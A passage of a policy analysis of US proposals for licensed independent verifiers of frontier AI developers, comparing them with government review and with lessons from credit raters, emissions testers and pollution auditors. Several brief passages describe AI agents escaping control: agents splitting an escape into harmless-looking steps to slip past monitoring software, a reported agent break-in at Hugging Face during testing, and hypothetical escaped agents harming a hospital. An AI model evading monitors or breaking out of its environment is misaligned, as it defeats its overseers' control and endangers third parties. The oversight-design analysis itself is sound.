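That criterion leaves a lot of room for judgment. Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion of benefits, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at 1% would expect a loss of $10 billion and approve the safeguards. If it put the chance at 5%, it would expect a loss of $50 billion and reject the same safeguards. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to prove either estimate wrong.

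Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take a client, so the duty would never begin if she never licensed one. After hiring one, developers would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to their staff and systems. Any security restrictions would have to be narrow, and the IVO would describe any important limits on its access in its report.

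The IVO would report at least every six months. Each report would start a series of deadlines:

- Day 0: The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it.
- Day 14: The developer must have told the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
- Day 21: The IVO must have given a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
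- Day 30: The developer must have sent the Under Secretary its response with the IVO's opinion, and published a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO learned that an earlier finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report, and the developer would have 21 days to respond to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident. The 72-hour deadline for referral to the Secretary of Commerce would apply to any imminent catastrophic risk.

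The developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or missing a deadline. But the bill doesn't expressly penalise leaving a fault uncorrected. A developer could reply on time that it disagrees with every recommendation, receive a damning opinion from the IVO and go on selling the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill lets the developer decide whether to release a dangerous model, when it has a strong incentive to do so. That objection looks right for risks that are serious but not imminent.

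The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Its first report would be due one year after enactment, probably before any IVO had finished an assessment.

### Revocation and immunity

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer was to blame for not carrying it out. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods.

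An IVO would thus have good reason to report every fault it finds. It might also add minor warnings to protect itself, although it could still lose its licence if it left out the important recommendation. But the bill never defines "verified". An IVO reports on a developer's safeguards and does not certify each model, so an IVO facing revocation would probably argue that it had verified nothing.

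The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Even an IVO that lied deliberately would owe nothing to a company whose factory burned down as a result. The bill forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so, so the main penalties would be revocation and prosecution under the general federal law on false statements.

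To see how much the immunity matters, suppose a licence brings an IVO $4 million in profit a year for ten years, or $40 million in total. An extra test costs $3 million and makes the IVO 10 percentage points less likely to miss a serious flaw. One in ten missed flaws leads to a disaster that causes $1 billion of damage.

| What the IVO faces after missing a flaw | What the test saves the IVO on average |
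|---|---|
| Revocation if there is a disaster, with immunity | $0.4 million |
| Revocation and a lawsuit, with only $20 million in assets to pay damages | $0.6 million |
| Revocation and a lawsuit, with $500 million of insurance | $5.4 million |
| Revocation whenever a government check exposes the flaw, with immunity, if the checks expose every flaw | $4 million |

Running the $3 million test would save the IVO money only in the last two cases. The insurance figure depends on insurers noticing the test and charging a careful IVO less. Professional pride and reputation would also matter, so real IVOs may be more careful than the table suggests.

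Immunity weakens the incentive that revocation creates, but abolishing it would achieve little if IVOs were too small to pay damages. Requiring insurance would do much more. The EU's AI Act makes notified bodies carry liability insurance unless their government takes on the liability.

The best argument for immunity is that firms might refuse to become IVOs if one mistake could bankrupt them, and insurers may not want to cover AI catastrophes at any reasonable price. Congress could address both problems by capping liability at an amount insurers will cover. It could also rely on frequent government checks, but then the government would need many of the experts private IVOs were supposed to supply.

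### When two verifiers disagree

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and by 2030 the Californian developer has hired two IVOs. It must hire the federal one. It chose to hire the other, which California designated, because some of its customers like to see a state-approved assessment.

In February the California IVO concludes that the developer's monitoring of its agents is adequate. In its tests, the monitoring software caught 97 of 100 escape attempts. In March the federal IVO tests the same software with agents that split an escape into many harmless-looking steps. The software catches only 71 of 100, and the federal IVO recommends that a person approve every use of the agents outside the company's network.

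| Consequence | California IVO's approval | Federal IVO's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the model | No effect, since the state requires no approval | No effect unless the Secretary issues an emergency order |
| Duty to respond | None | Written response in 14 days, report to the Under Secretary in 30 |
| Publication | The developer's choice | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Lawsuit by an injured customer | The court can consider it but need not accept it | No special rule, so the judge applies the ordinary rules of evidence |

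No rule makes either finding override the other. SB 813 directs the California agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to let companies reuse similar audits, but it does not cover audits that disagree. The FRONTIER bill's limits on state audit laws would probably not resolve a disagreement either, because SB 813 imposes no obligations on developers. The developer need only answer the federal report to comply with both laws.

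The federal finding would matter more in practice because the developer has to respond to it. If an escaped agent later harmed a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would tell the jury that the developer had ignored the March warning, and the developer would point to the February approval. The abandoned version of SB 813 would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, which would have put the hospital at a disadvantage from the start. Under the enacted law, the jury could decide which test was more realistic.

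Officials could also investigate the disagreement. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the federal IVO's result. The California agency could ask whether its IVO had been careless, since it must consider doubts about an IVO's competence when deciding whether to remove one. Neither has to tell the other what it finds. Requiring them to exchange adverse findings would be a simple improvement, and the EU already requires notified bodies to tell one another when they refuse or withdraw a certificate.

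### Government review instead

Some legislators want the government to examine models itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November 2026 that outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. A week earlier, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill's terms.

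Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, access to a powerful model before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

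This would be a real barrier to release, unlike an IVO's report, and would replace the voluntary reviews under Trump's executive order of June 2. In a separate draft, Senate negotiators have considered a similar power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Gottheimer's point about clearances is strong. An intelligence agency knows which weaknesses foreign hackers are exploiting, and it can't share all of that with a private firm. It can also test a model on classified weapons questions that no commercial auditor should hold.

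His point about capacity is less convincing, because the government may not have enough people either. Suppose five developers each release twelve new or substantially modified models a year, so 60 need review. Three NSA teams taking 30 days per review could finish about 36, so about 24 models would go on sale unreviewed. If every review took the full 60 days, the teams would finish only 18. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made the same criticism of another proposal for government testing with a deadline, saying it would bind developers only as far as the agency's capacity allowed.

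The Institute nevertheless thinks that government assessment could be faster to set up than a new private industry, and more independent, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. This seems right, because a private market works best with many customers. An IVO with two clients would lose half its income if one left, whereas a government team does not depend on the developer's fees.

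Developers object to compulsory review mainly because it delays releases. If a new model would raise the Californian developer's revenue by $1.2 billion a year, a 60-day wait would cost it about $200 million. IVOs would work alongside the developer and could not delay a release. But one or two months is a modest wait for a product that could help someone build a biological weapon, and Gottheimer's deadline limits how long an administration could hold up a company it disliked.

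Government reviewers have conflicts of interest too. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer not to disclose a model's most useful hacking skills. Officials may also hope for jobs at the companies they review. Neither private IVOs nor the NSA are fully independent, because IVOs depend on their clients for money and the NSA depends on politicians for its budget and leadership.

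The two systems would also cover different stages. Gottheimer's reviews would take place before release, while the FRONTIER bill's IVOs would examine internal use too, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test inside the company. A sensible division would be for the NSA to use its secret knowledge to test dangerous abilities, and for IVOs to monitor how developers run their laboratories from month to month.

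Congress would have to reconcile the two bills. The FRONTIER bill's emergency orders would be the only federal remedy for an imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly referred to the section that creates them. Without that reference, a developer could argue that the NSA had no power to hold back the most dangerous models.

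## What happens when developers choose their certifier or regulator

Under the FRONTIER bill, a very large developer would have to hire a licensed IVO but could choose which one. The hypothetical Californian developer could interview several, hire the one it liked best and replace it later. This freedom might lead IVOs to invent better tests or to be lenient.

### The case for competition

The design resembles an earlier proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and expanded it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it by their own methods. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch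 to another.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because any regulator that fails to deliver the outcome the government sets would lose its licence. They would also have more power than the bill's IVOs, since they could set requirements for their clients and collect fines.

Hadfield and Clark want a regulatory market because they think the existing rules lack technical content. The EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 both require companies to manage risks, but neither specifies how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Governments struggle to hire the engineers who could work this out. Industry standards bodies have the engineers but do not answer to voters. In a regulatory market, investors would pay for the research and elected governments would still set the goals.

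The proposal would also let one examination serve several countries. In one example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for bias. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the finished system, and one uses jury-like panels. Canada licenses all seven. Japan distrusts the panels and licenses the other six, while the United Arab Emirates distrusts the data audits and licenses the other four. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries without any country having to accept another's judgment.

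Fathom makes a similar case for competing IVOs. It argues that AI changes too quickly for a legislature to write good tests into law, so the law should set one public standard and let IVOs improve their methods. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that IVOs would compete for a good reputation, because no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive IVO.

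That is true, but a lenient IVO can also be fast, competent and cheap. Nothing on King's list gives an IVO a reason to be strict. That would have to come from customers who value a tough report, or from the government's threat to revoke the licence, which he also mentions.

The threat works best when the government can measure outcomes. It can count car crashes, but AI catastrophes should be rare even if the IVOs are bad. If a strict IVO's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient IVO's clients have a 2% chance, then after five years the strict IVO has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. A government that waited for disasters probably couldn't tell them apart.

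Hadfield and Clark address this for biological weapons by proposing an expert group that would judge whether each private regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model could not help terrorists make certain toxins, and would keep re-examining the tests. This is sensible, but the experts would be judging methods, much as in ordinary regulation, and the government would have to find the experts.

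Two of the other advantages they claim are weak for frontier AI. They point out that five or ten private regulators are easier to watch than 1,000 companies, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. They also expect private regulators to expose rivals that cheat, but under the FRONTIER bill a rival IVO would see only the redacted version of a report, which may leave out the evidence it needs.

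### How many approvals a model needs

Suppose five certifiers each pass 10% of unsafe models and refuse 5% of safe ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, which is optimistic.

| Approvals required | Chance that an unsafe model gets through | Chance that a safe model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | Less than one in a million |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 23% |

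If a developer needs approval from only one of the five certifiers, an unsafe model fails only if all five refuse it. Each refuses it with probability 0.9, so all five refuse it 59% of the time (0.9^5) and it gets through the other 41%. If the developer needs all five approvals, the chance of an unsafe model getting through falls to 1 in 100,000 (0.1^5), but the rule also blocks 23% of safe models.

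Requiring three approvals out of five does well on both counts, but each model would need five assessments, and there may not be five competent certifiers.

The 41% figure applies if a developer can try one certifier after another and ignore the refusals. The FRONTIER bill would make this harder, because the Under Secretary would also receive any unfavourable report. A developer could still ask about an IVO's methods and likely concerns before signing a contract. The EU's AI Act requires a company applying to a notified body to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another.

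Developers do not need repeated attempts if they know which certifier is lenient. Suppose four of the five wrongly pass 5% of unsafe models and the other passes 30%. The average is still 10%, but a developer that knows its model is unsafe can apply to the lenient one and have a 30% chance of approval. If most developers do this, the average quality of certifiers is a poor guide to the quality of certificates.

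### When a certifier would refuse a client

The developer pays the IVO and can leave, so an IVO that writes a harsh report may lose a customer. An IVO that cares only about money will refuse to pass a bad client when

chance of exposure × value of its licence > fee from the client.

Suppose an IVO would earn a $5 million fee for passing a bad client, and its licence is worth $40 million in future profit. If the government has a 10% chance of discovering the false approval and revoking the licence, the IVO's expected loss is $4 million. That is less than the fee, so the IVO passes the client. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $8 million and the IVO refuses. The expected loss equals the fee when the chance is 12.5%.

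Rivalry can reduce the value of the licence, because new competitors take some of the future business. If the value falls to $20 million, a 20% chance of exposure means an expected loss of only $4 million, and the IVO now passes the bad client. The chance of exposure needed to deter it has risen to 25%. If rivalry also halved the fee, that threshold would stay at 12.5%, because it depends on the size of one client's fee relative to the value of the licence.

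This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because each client would provide a large share of an IVO's income. Suppose an IVO has several equal clients, and any of them would leave for good after a harsh report. With eight clients, each provides an eighth of its income, so the threshold is again a 12.5% chance of exposure, and with two it rises to 50%. An IVO with only one client would never refuse that client, since losing it would be as bad as losing the licence.

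If five developers shared two IVOs, one IVO would have two clients and the other three. If there were three IVOs, at least one IVO would have no more than one client. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three AI companies could hardly support a competitive market of private regulators.

IVOs with more scruples than this would refuse more often, but they would also find it harder to attract clients.

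### Credit raters and emissions testers

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. They grade the risk that a company will fail to repay its bonds, and the company pays for the grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until the late 1990s. A third agency, Fitch, then grew from less than a tenth of ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

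Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Its average share rose from 8% in 1995–2000 to 28% in 2001–2006 in construction, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to examine how Moody's and S&P responded.

They found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. When Fitch's share rose by about 14 percentage points, roughly one company in five moved up one step on the rating scale, for example from A− to A. The effect fell to about one company in nine when they compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances.

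The ratings also became less informative. Companies with a low, "speculative" rating should default much more often than companies with a high one. They were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large. Ratings became a poorer guide to the interest rates investors demanded, too.

Becker and Milbourn found that company accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that Fitch hadn't simply grown in industries where default was hard to predict. They also doubt that companies were shopping for ratings, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all of these bonds whether or not the company paid. Their preferred explanation is that competition reduced the profit an agency could expect from a good reputation, so agencies put less effort into protecting theirs. A fall in the value of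 an IVO's licence would have the same effect.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. After adjusting for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Such differences can distort the results of this kind of study, so it would be unwise to rely on the rise in ratings alone.

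Competition has also improved some ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which insurance companies' ratings became more informative after S&P began to compete with the only established agency. They also cite evidence that competition helps among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. Investors soon learn whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond may take ten or twenty years to mature. IVOs would be more like bond raters, because the companies they examine would pay them and a bad assessment could go unnoticed for years.

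Vehicle testing offers a much larger set of cases. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers about 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State, where drivers choose and pay the garage that decides whether their car pollutes too much to be driven. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. After failing a car, a garage was also more likely to lose the customer if other garages were nearby.

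New York limits what garages can charge for the test, so they had little room to compete on price and may have competed on leniency instead. IVOs could compete by cutting their fees, so they might be less tempted to be lenient. But an IVO's fee is tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue, so the developer might care less about a discount than about a lenient report.

The study was observational, and garages with many neighbours may differ in other ways. Still, garages lost customers after failing a car, which is direct evidence of the pressure that a paying client can apply. This is discouraging for AI oversight because the garages' test has a clear pass mark, while an IVO judging whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate" would have far more room to be generous without breaking a rule.

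### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which kept choosing and paying its own auditors.

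For the other group, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made up or adjusted the numbers.

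Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so the reform did more than replace dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about it.

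The state already certified these auditors and could in principle remove dishonest ones, but the threat of removal had little effect while nobody repeated their measurements. The FRONTIER bill would rely heavily on a similar threat.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. AI safeguards are also much harder to measure than smoke. Two engineers with working instruments should get nearly the same reading from a chimney, but two competent IVOs could disagree in good faith about a model. If a government treated every such disagreement as cheating, IVOs would learn to copy each other's methods, and the variety that Fathom wants would disappear.

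### Countrywide's change of regulator

A company can sometimes choose its regulator as well as its certifier. American banks could do this before the 2008 financial crisis by changing their type of charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, turned its national bank into a savings institution. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) then took over supervision of the bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and of the parent company from the Federal Reserve.

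The OTS depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of its revenue. In 2008 Appelbaum and Nakashima reported in *The Washington Post* that Countrywide executives said the OTS had presented itself as a less antagonistic regulator than the Comptroller.

Within 18 months of the switch, Countrywide nearly ran out of cash and sold itself to Bank of America, and two other large lenders that the OTS supervised, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, failed. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and gave most of its work to the Comptroller.

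Countrywide's switch in March 2007 is a good example of a company choosing a friendlier regulator, but it is hard to tell from this case how much damage the choice did. Countrywide had already made many of its worst loans under the supposedly tougher agencies. The mortgage market was also collapsing when it switched, so it would probably have been in trouble under any regulator.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence. State and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how both treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. A bank could therefore benefit from choosing its examiner even if every regulator applied the same law.

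The Dodd-Frank Act also generally stops a bank from changing its charter while it is under a serious enforcement order, unless both regulators agree on a plan to deal with the problem. Congress could similarly bar an AI developer from replacing its IVO while important recommendations remain open. The FRONTIER bill has no such rule. Adding one would still let careful developers change IVOs for ordinary reasons such as price.

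### Whether AI developers relocate

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its training or headquarters to escape an AI safety law, though there have been several threats and warnings. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a stricter predecessor of SB 53 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The governor vetoed that bill, so the warning was never tested.

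In September 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over the state's scrutiny of its corporate restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and the next month it promised California's attorney general that it would stay. This episode is better evidence of lobbying than of relocation, because a threat to leave can influence a legislature even if the company would never carry it out.

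Some companies' location decisions had causes other than AI regulation. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, and he blamed a state law on schools and children's gender identity. Developers have built large data centres in Texas, where land and electricity are easier to get. Anthropic announced data centres in both Texas and New York in November 2025, five months after New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill.

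Developers would gain little by relocating under the current frontier laws, because these laws depend on where a model's users are. The fact that developers have not relocated therefore does not show that they would stay under a law that applied only where training takes place. Many of them rent computing from cloud companies with data centres in several countries, so moving a training run could be quite cheap.

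Other kinds of law have affected where AI companies work. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, soon after the US Treasury asked about an American investment in it. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were training models in Southeast Asia to use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. This is the clearest evidence that training can move when a rule depends on location, but these companies moved it to get chips they could not buy at home, which is a stronger reason than avoiding paperwork.

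Environmental rules may also have influenced where xAI put its gas turbines. After a dispute about unpermitted turbines at its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, the company placed turbines for its second one across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let it run them temporarily without an air permit. The site was also a former power plant close to the data centre, so the permit exemption was probably not the only reason xAI chose it.

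For now, choosing a regulator within a market is more practical than leaving the market. A company's choice of EU headquarters determines its lead privacy authority, as OpenAI's case in Ireland showed. Even then, it is hard to prove that a company chose Ireland for its regulator, because the country's low taxes and English-speaking workforce also attract technology companies.

### What the AI schemes do about it

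The condition for refusing a bad client suggests three ways to make certifiers stricter. First, a government can reduce the fee a client can take away, by assigning certifiers at random or pooling fees. Rotation, in which a developer must change certifier every few years, also does this, because the certifier will soon lose that client anyway. Second, a government can raise the chance of exposure through rechecks. Third, it can increase what a certifier loses if exposed by revoking its licence, provided the licence is worth a lot.

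| Remedy | IVOs under the FRONTIER bill | Closest example elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No, the developer chooses | The European Commission assigns a notified body for some high-risk systems, though not necessarily at random |
| Pooled fees | No, the developer pays its own IVO | Anthropic has suggested pooled funding |
| Rechecks | The Under Secretary may order them, but has no minimum number to meet | EU market surveillance authorities can examine certified products |
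| Rotation | No requirement | US law makes lead partners in company audits rotate after five years |
| Revocation | Compulsory on six grounds | California and the EU can also remove approved certifiers |

The FRONTIER bill thus depends mainly on revocation, which is the weakest remedy to use alone. Illinois lacks even that remedy because nobody approves its auditors. The EU goes furthest in assigning certifiers to developers, but only for some high-risk systems. None of these schemes combines random assignment, pooled fees and regular rechecks, as the Gujarat experiment did.

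Random assignment would be harder with IVOs than with pollution auditors. An IVO that specialises in biological weapons may be a poor choice for a developer whose main danger is hacking. With only two or three IVOs, a developer would have a good chance of getting the lenient one. A reasonable compromise would be for the Under Secretary to pick from the IVOs with the right expertise. IVOs would then compete less on price and service, so she would also have to watch for any that became slow or careless once their work was guaranteed.

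Pooled fees fit the bill's structure better. Under the U.S. House text, large developers would already pay the Under Secretary a registration fee. Congress could add the cost of IVOs to that fee and have the Under Secretary pay the IVOs. But pooling would achieve little if developers still chose their IVOs, because their choice would still determine which IVO gets paid.

Other proposals focus on the certifier's staff. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would help with personal conflicts of interest, but the certifier itself would still depend on its clients for business.

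Governments can also reward private regulators directly for good work. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because AI companies would learn how closely each regulator checks and adjust to it. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught. This approach also depends on rechecks, because somebody has to find out what the regulators missed.

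Rechecking reports would take unusually little work in frontier AI because there would be so few of them. If five developers each received two IVO reports a year, there would be only ten. Suppose a recheck exposes a false approval 80% of the time. Rechecking two of the ten reports at random would then give a 16% chance of exposure. That is enough to deter an IVO with eight clients, which requires more than 12.5%, but far too little to deter one with two clients, which requires more than 50%. To pass 50%, the government would have to recheck seven reports, which would give a 56% chance. Fully rechecking seven reports a year would still take a skilled team, but it would be a much smaller task than reviewing every new model before release.

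In a small market, the government may also be afraid to use revocation. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its criminal indictment over Enron, leaving four large firms to audit most big American companies. When prosecutors investigated KPMG, one of the four, over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled without a trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three. An Under Secretary with only two IVOs would face the same problem. She could make a more believable threat with smaller penalties, such as a temporary ban on new clients, but the bill would need to authorise them clearly.

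The Under Secretary could start rechecks under the bill as written, which lets her order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. The bill does not require a different IVO to do this assessment. An IVO that checked its own report would have a strong incentive to confirm it, so her rules should require another IVO or a government team to do the recheck. She could also announce that she will recheck a fixed, randomly chosen share of reports each year, so that IVOs know the risk of a recheck before they decide how strict to be.

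## Whether several authorities can coexist

Several authorities coexist stably if none of them can gain by absorbing, undercutting or ignoring another, and if their disputes end without a breakdown. Many of the arrangements for AI fail part of this test. The FRONTIER bill would absorb much of the states' power over frontier models. Italy's privacy regulator kept part of a case that the Court of Rome said belonged to Ireland's. A country that wants data centres could undercut its neighbours with looser rules.

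Authorities can coexist stably without agreeing or regulating well. Euratom and the IAEA duplicated each other's nuclear inspections for almost two decades, and both survived. Two regulators that approved every AI model would also be stable, because their decisions would never conflict.

### Nozick's rival protection agencies

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considered a harder version of the problem, in which there is no government at all. People buy protection from private agencies that investigate wrongs, judge them and punish the guilty. Suppose one agency's client accuses another agency's client of theft. The accuser's agency finds the man guilty and tries to punish him, while his own agency finds him innocent and defends him. Nozick thought that only three outcomes were worth considering:

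- One agency keeps winning the fights, and the loser's clients move to the winner.
- Each agency wins near its own headquarters, and people move house or change agency until each agency has its own territory.
- The agencies fight evenly, or foresee that they would, and agree to obey a third party when they disagree.

In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system of justice. Nozick concluded that something very like a minimal state would arise without anybody planning it.

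He thought protection differed from other goods because its value depends on how strong everyone else's protection is. A weak protection agency can't defend its clients against those of a stronger one, whereas a second-rate bakery can still feed its customers. As clients leave, the agency becomes weaker and loses more of them.

It isn't clear that one agency would come to dominate an area. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, accepts that this could happen but thinks stalemates and stable markets are more likely. The economist Murray Rothbard, in a reply to Nozick carried by Mises Daily, argued that battles would be expensive and would drive clients away. He expected agencies to agree in advance on which appeals court to use, and to advertise the agreement as part of their service.

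Rothbard's appeals courts look much like Nozick's third outcome, so their disagreement is partly about terms. Nozick regarded agencies with a shared court as parts of a single system. Warren calls it an abuse of language to describe such a federation as a monopoly, and repeats a joke by the libertarian writer Roy Childs that all the world's farmers would then have a monopoly on food. Warren is arguing against the state in general, but he seems right about this. A shared court can settle a dispute between two agencies without taking over their investigators or clients. Nozick's argument shows at most that there must be one final judge, not that there must be one agency.

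Within the United States and the EU, federal courts and the EU's Court of Justice have the final say when AI regulators dispute who has jurisdiction. No court has that power between the United States, the EU and China, so each mostly controls its own market, as in Nozick's second outcome. Guey and colleagues interpret China's new AI organisation, WAICO, as "competitive regime creation", in which governments that dislike the existing bodies build their own. Dividing control by territory works less well when harm crosses borders. If an AI agent escapes in California and breaks into a Dutch company, both governments have a claim to the case, and neither has to accept the other's decision.

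### Cooperation and collusion

In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection to competing agencies. If they can cooperate well enough to keep the peace, they can also cooperate to exploit their customers, and may end up as a government.

Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, replied that arbitration and collusion are different kinds of cooperation. Some agreements enforce themselves. Once everyone drives on the right, nobody wants to drive on the left. They argued that peaceful arbitration is similar, because a fight costs an agency more than a typical case is worth. A price cartel needs enforcement, because each member can win customers by secretly charging less than the others. Agencies might therefore arbitrate but fail to collude. They also found support in case studies of how networks of companies behaved before and after antitrust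 law.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accepted that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but argued that the gap is small. They imagined a dispute between two agencies, Able and Baker, in which each can challenge the other or back down. Each would most like to challenge while the other backs down, and both do worst if they fight, so either would back down if it were sure the other would fight. The agencies care which of them backs down, unlike drivers who only need to agree on a side of the road.

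An arbitrator can solve the problem by deciding which agency should back down in each dispute. But somebody must appoint the arbitrators, decide which agencies belong to the network and expel those that ignore rulings. A network with these powers can also refuse to arbitrate with a new agency ("Young Guns" in Cowen and Sutter's account). The newcomer must then either fight over every dispute, which is expensive, or keep backing down, which makes it useless to its clients.

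A member could make its own deal with Young Guns, but the network might expel it, and its clients might leave for a member that refuses such deals. So, unlike a member of a price cartel, it might not gain by cheating.

Cowen and Sutter's example is the NCAA, which runs American college sports. Colleges set it up in the early 1900s to make football less violent. By 1952 it was punishing colleges that paid their players, which kept player costs low for all the colleges.

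Cowen and Sutter have the better argument about newcomers. They admit that the later steps, in which the network begins to tax people and becomes a government, are more speculative. They also point out that governments now exist almost everywhere. This is weak evidence, since many governments began with conquest rather than with a network of arbitrators. Warren adds that people lived without states for most of human history.

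If there are only a few agencies, they may not need a network, because each pair can make its own agreement. Then no central body could expel a member for treating a newcomer fairly. Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, takes the danger of collusion seriously and proposes allowing private law under antitrust rules. That is a sensible compromise, but somebody above the agencies has to enforce those rules, and the point of the original argument was to do without such a body.

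### Where public regulators differ

Public regulators do not compete for clients. Taxes or compulsory fees fund most of them, and a New Yorker who prefers California's AI law cannot subscribe to it. If New York loses a lawsuit over jurisdiction, it keeps its residents and its budget, so the loss does not start the spiral of lost disputes and lost clients that ruins Nozick's weaker agency.

In AI regulation, the developer is the party most able to move to another regulator, and the regulator is there to protect other people from the developer. A developer that goes looking for a regulator will probably want a mild one, whereas clients of Nozick's protection agencies look for the strongest because they are paying for their own protection. So competition among regulators is more likely to produce several weak ones than the one very strong agency that might result from competition among protection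 agencies.

A public regulator can still become dominant, but it does so through legislation. Congress could displace the state frontier AI laws with a single statute, however well the states were enforcing them.

Private certifiers are closer to Nozick's agencies, and Cowen's worry applies to them more directly. Suppose three licensed IVOs agree to reuse each other's test results so that developers don't pay for the same test twice. They will need common methods and some way to exclude careless members. If a fourth IVO arrives with a tougher test, the three could declare its methods incompatible. Developers who hired it would then have to pay for every test from scratch, so most would stay away. To prevent this, the government, not the existing members, should decide who can join the agreement.

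### Two regulators tempted to loosen their rules

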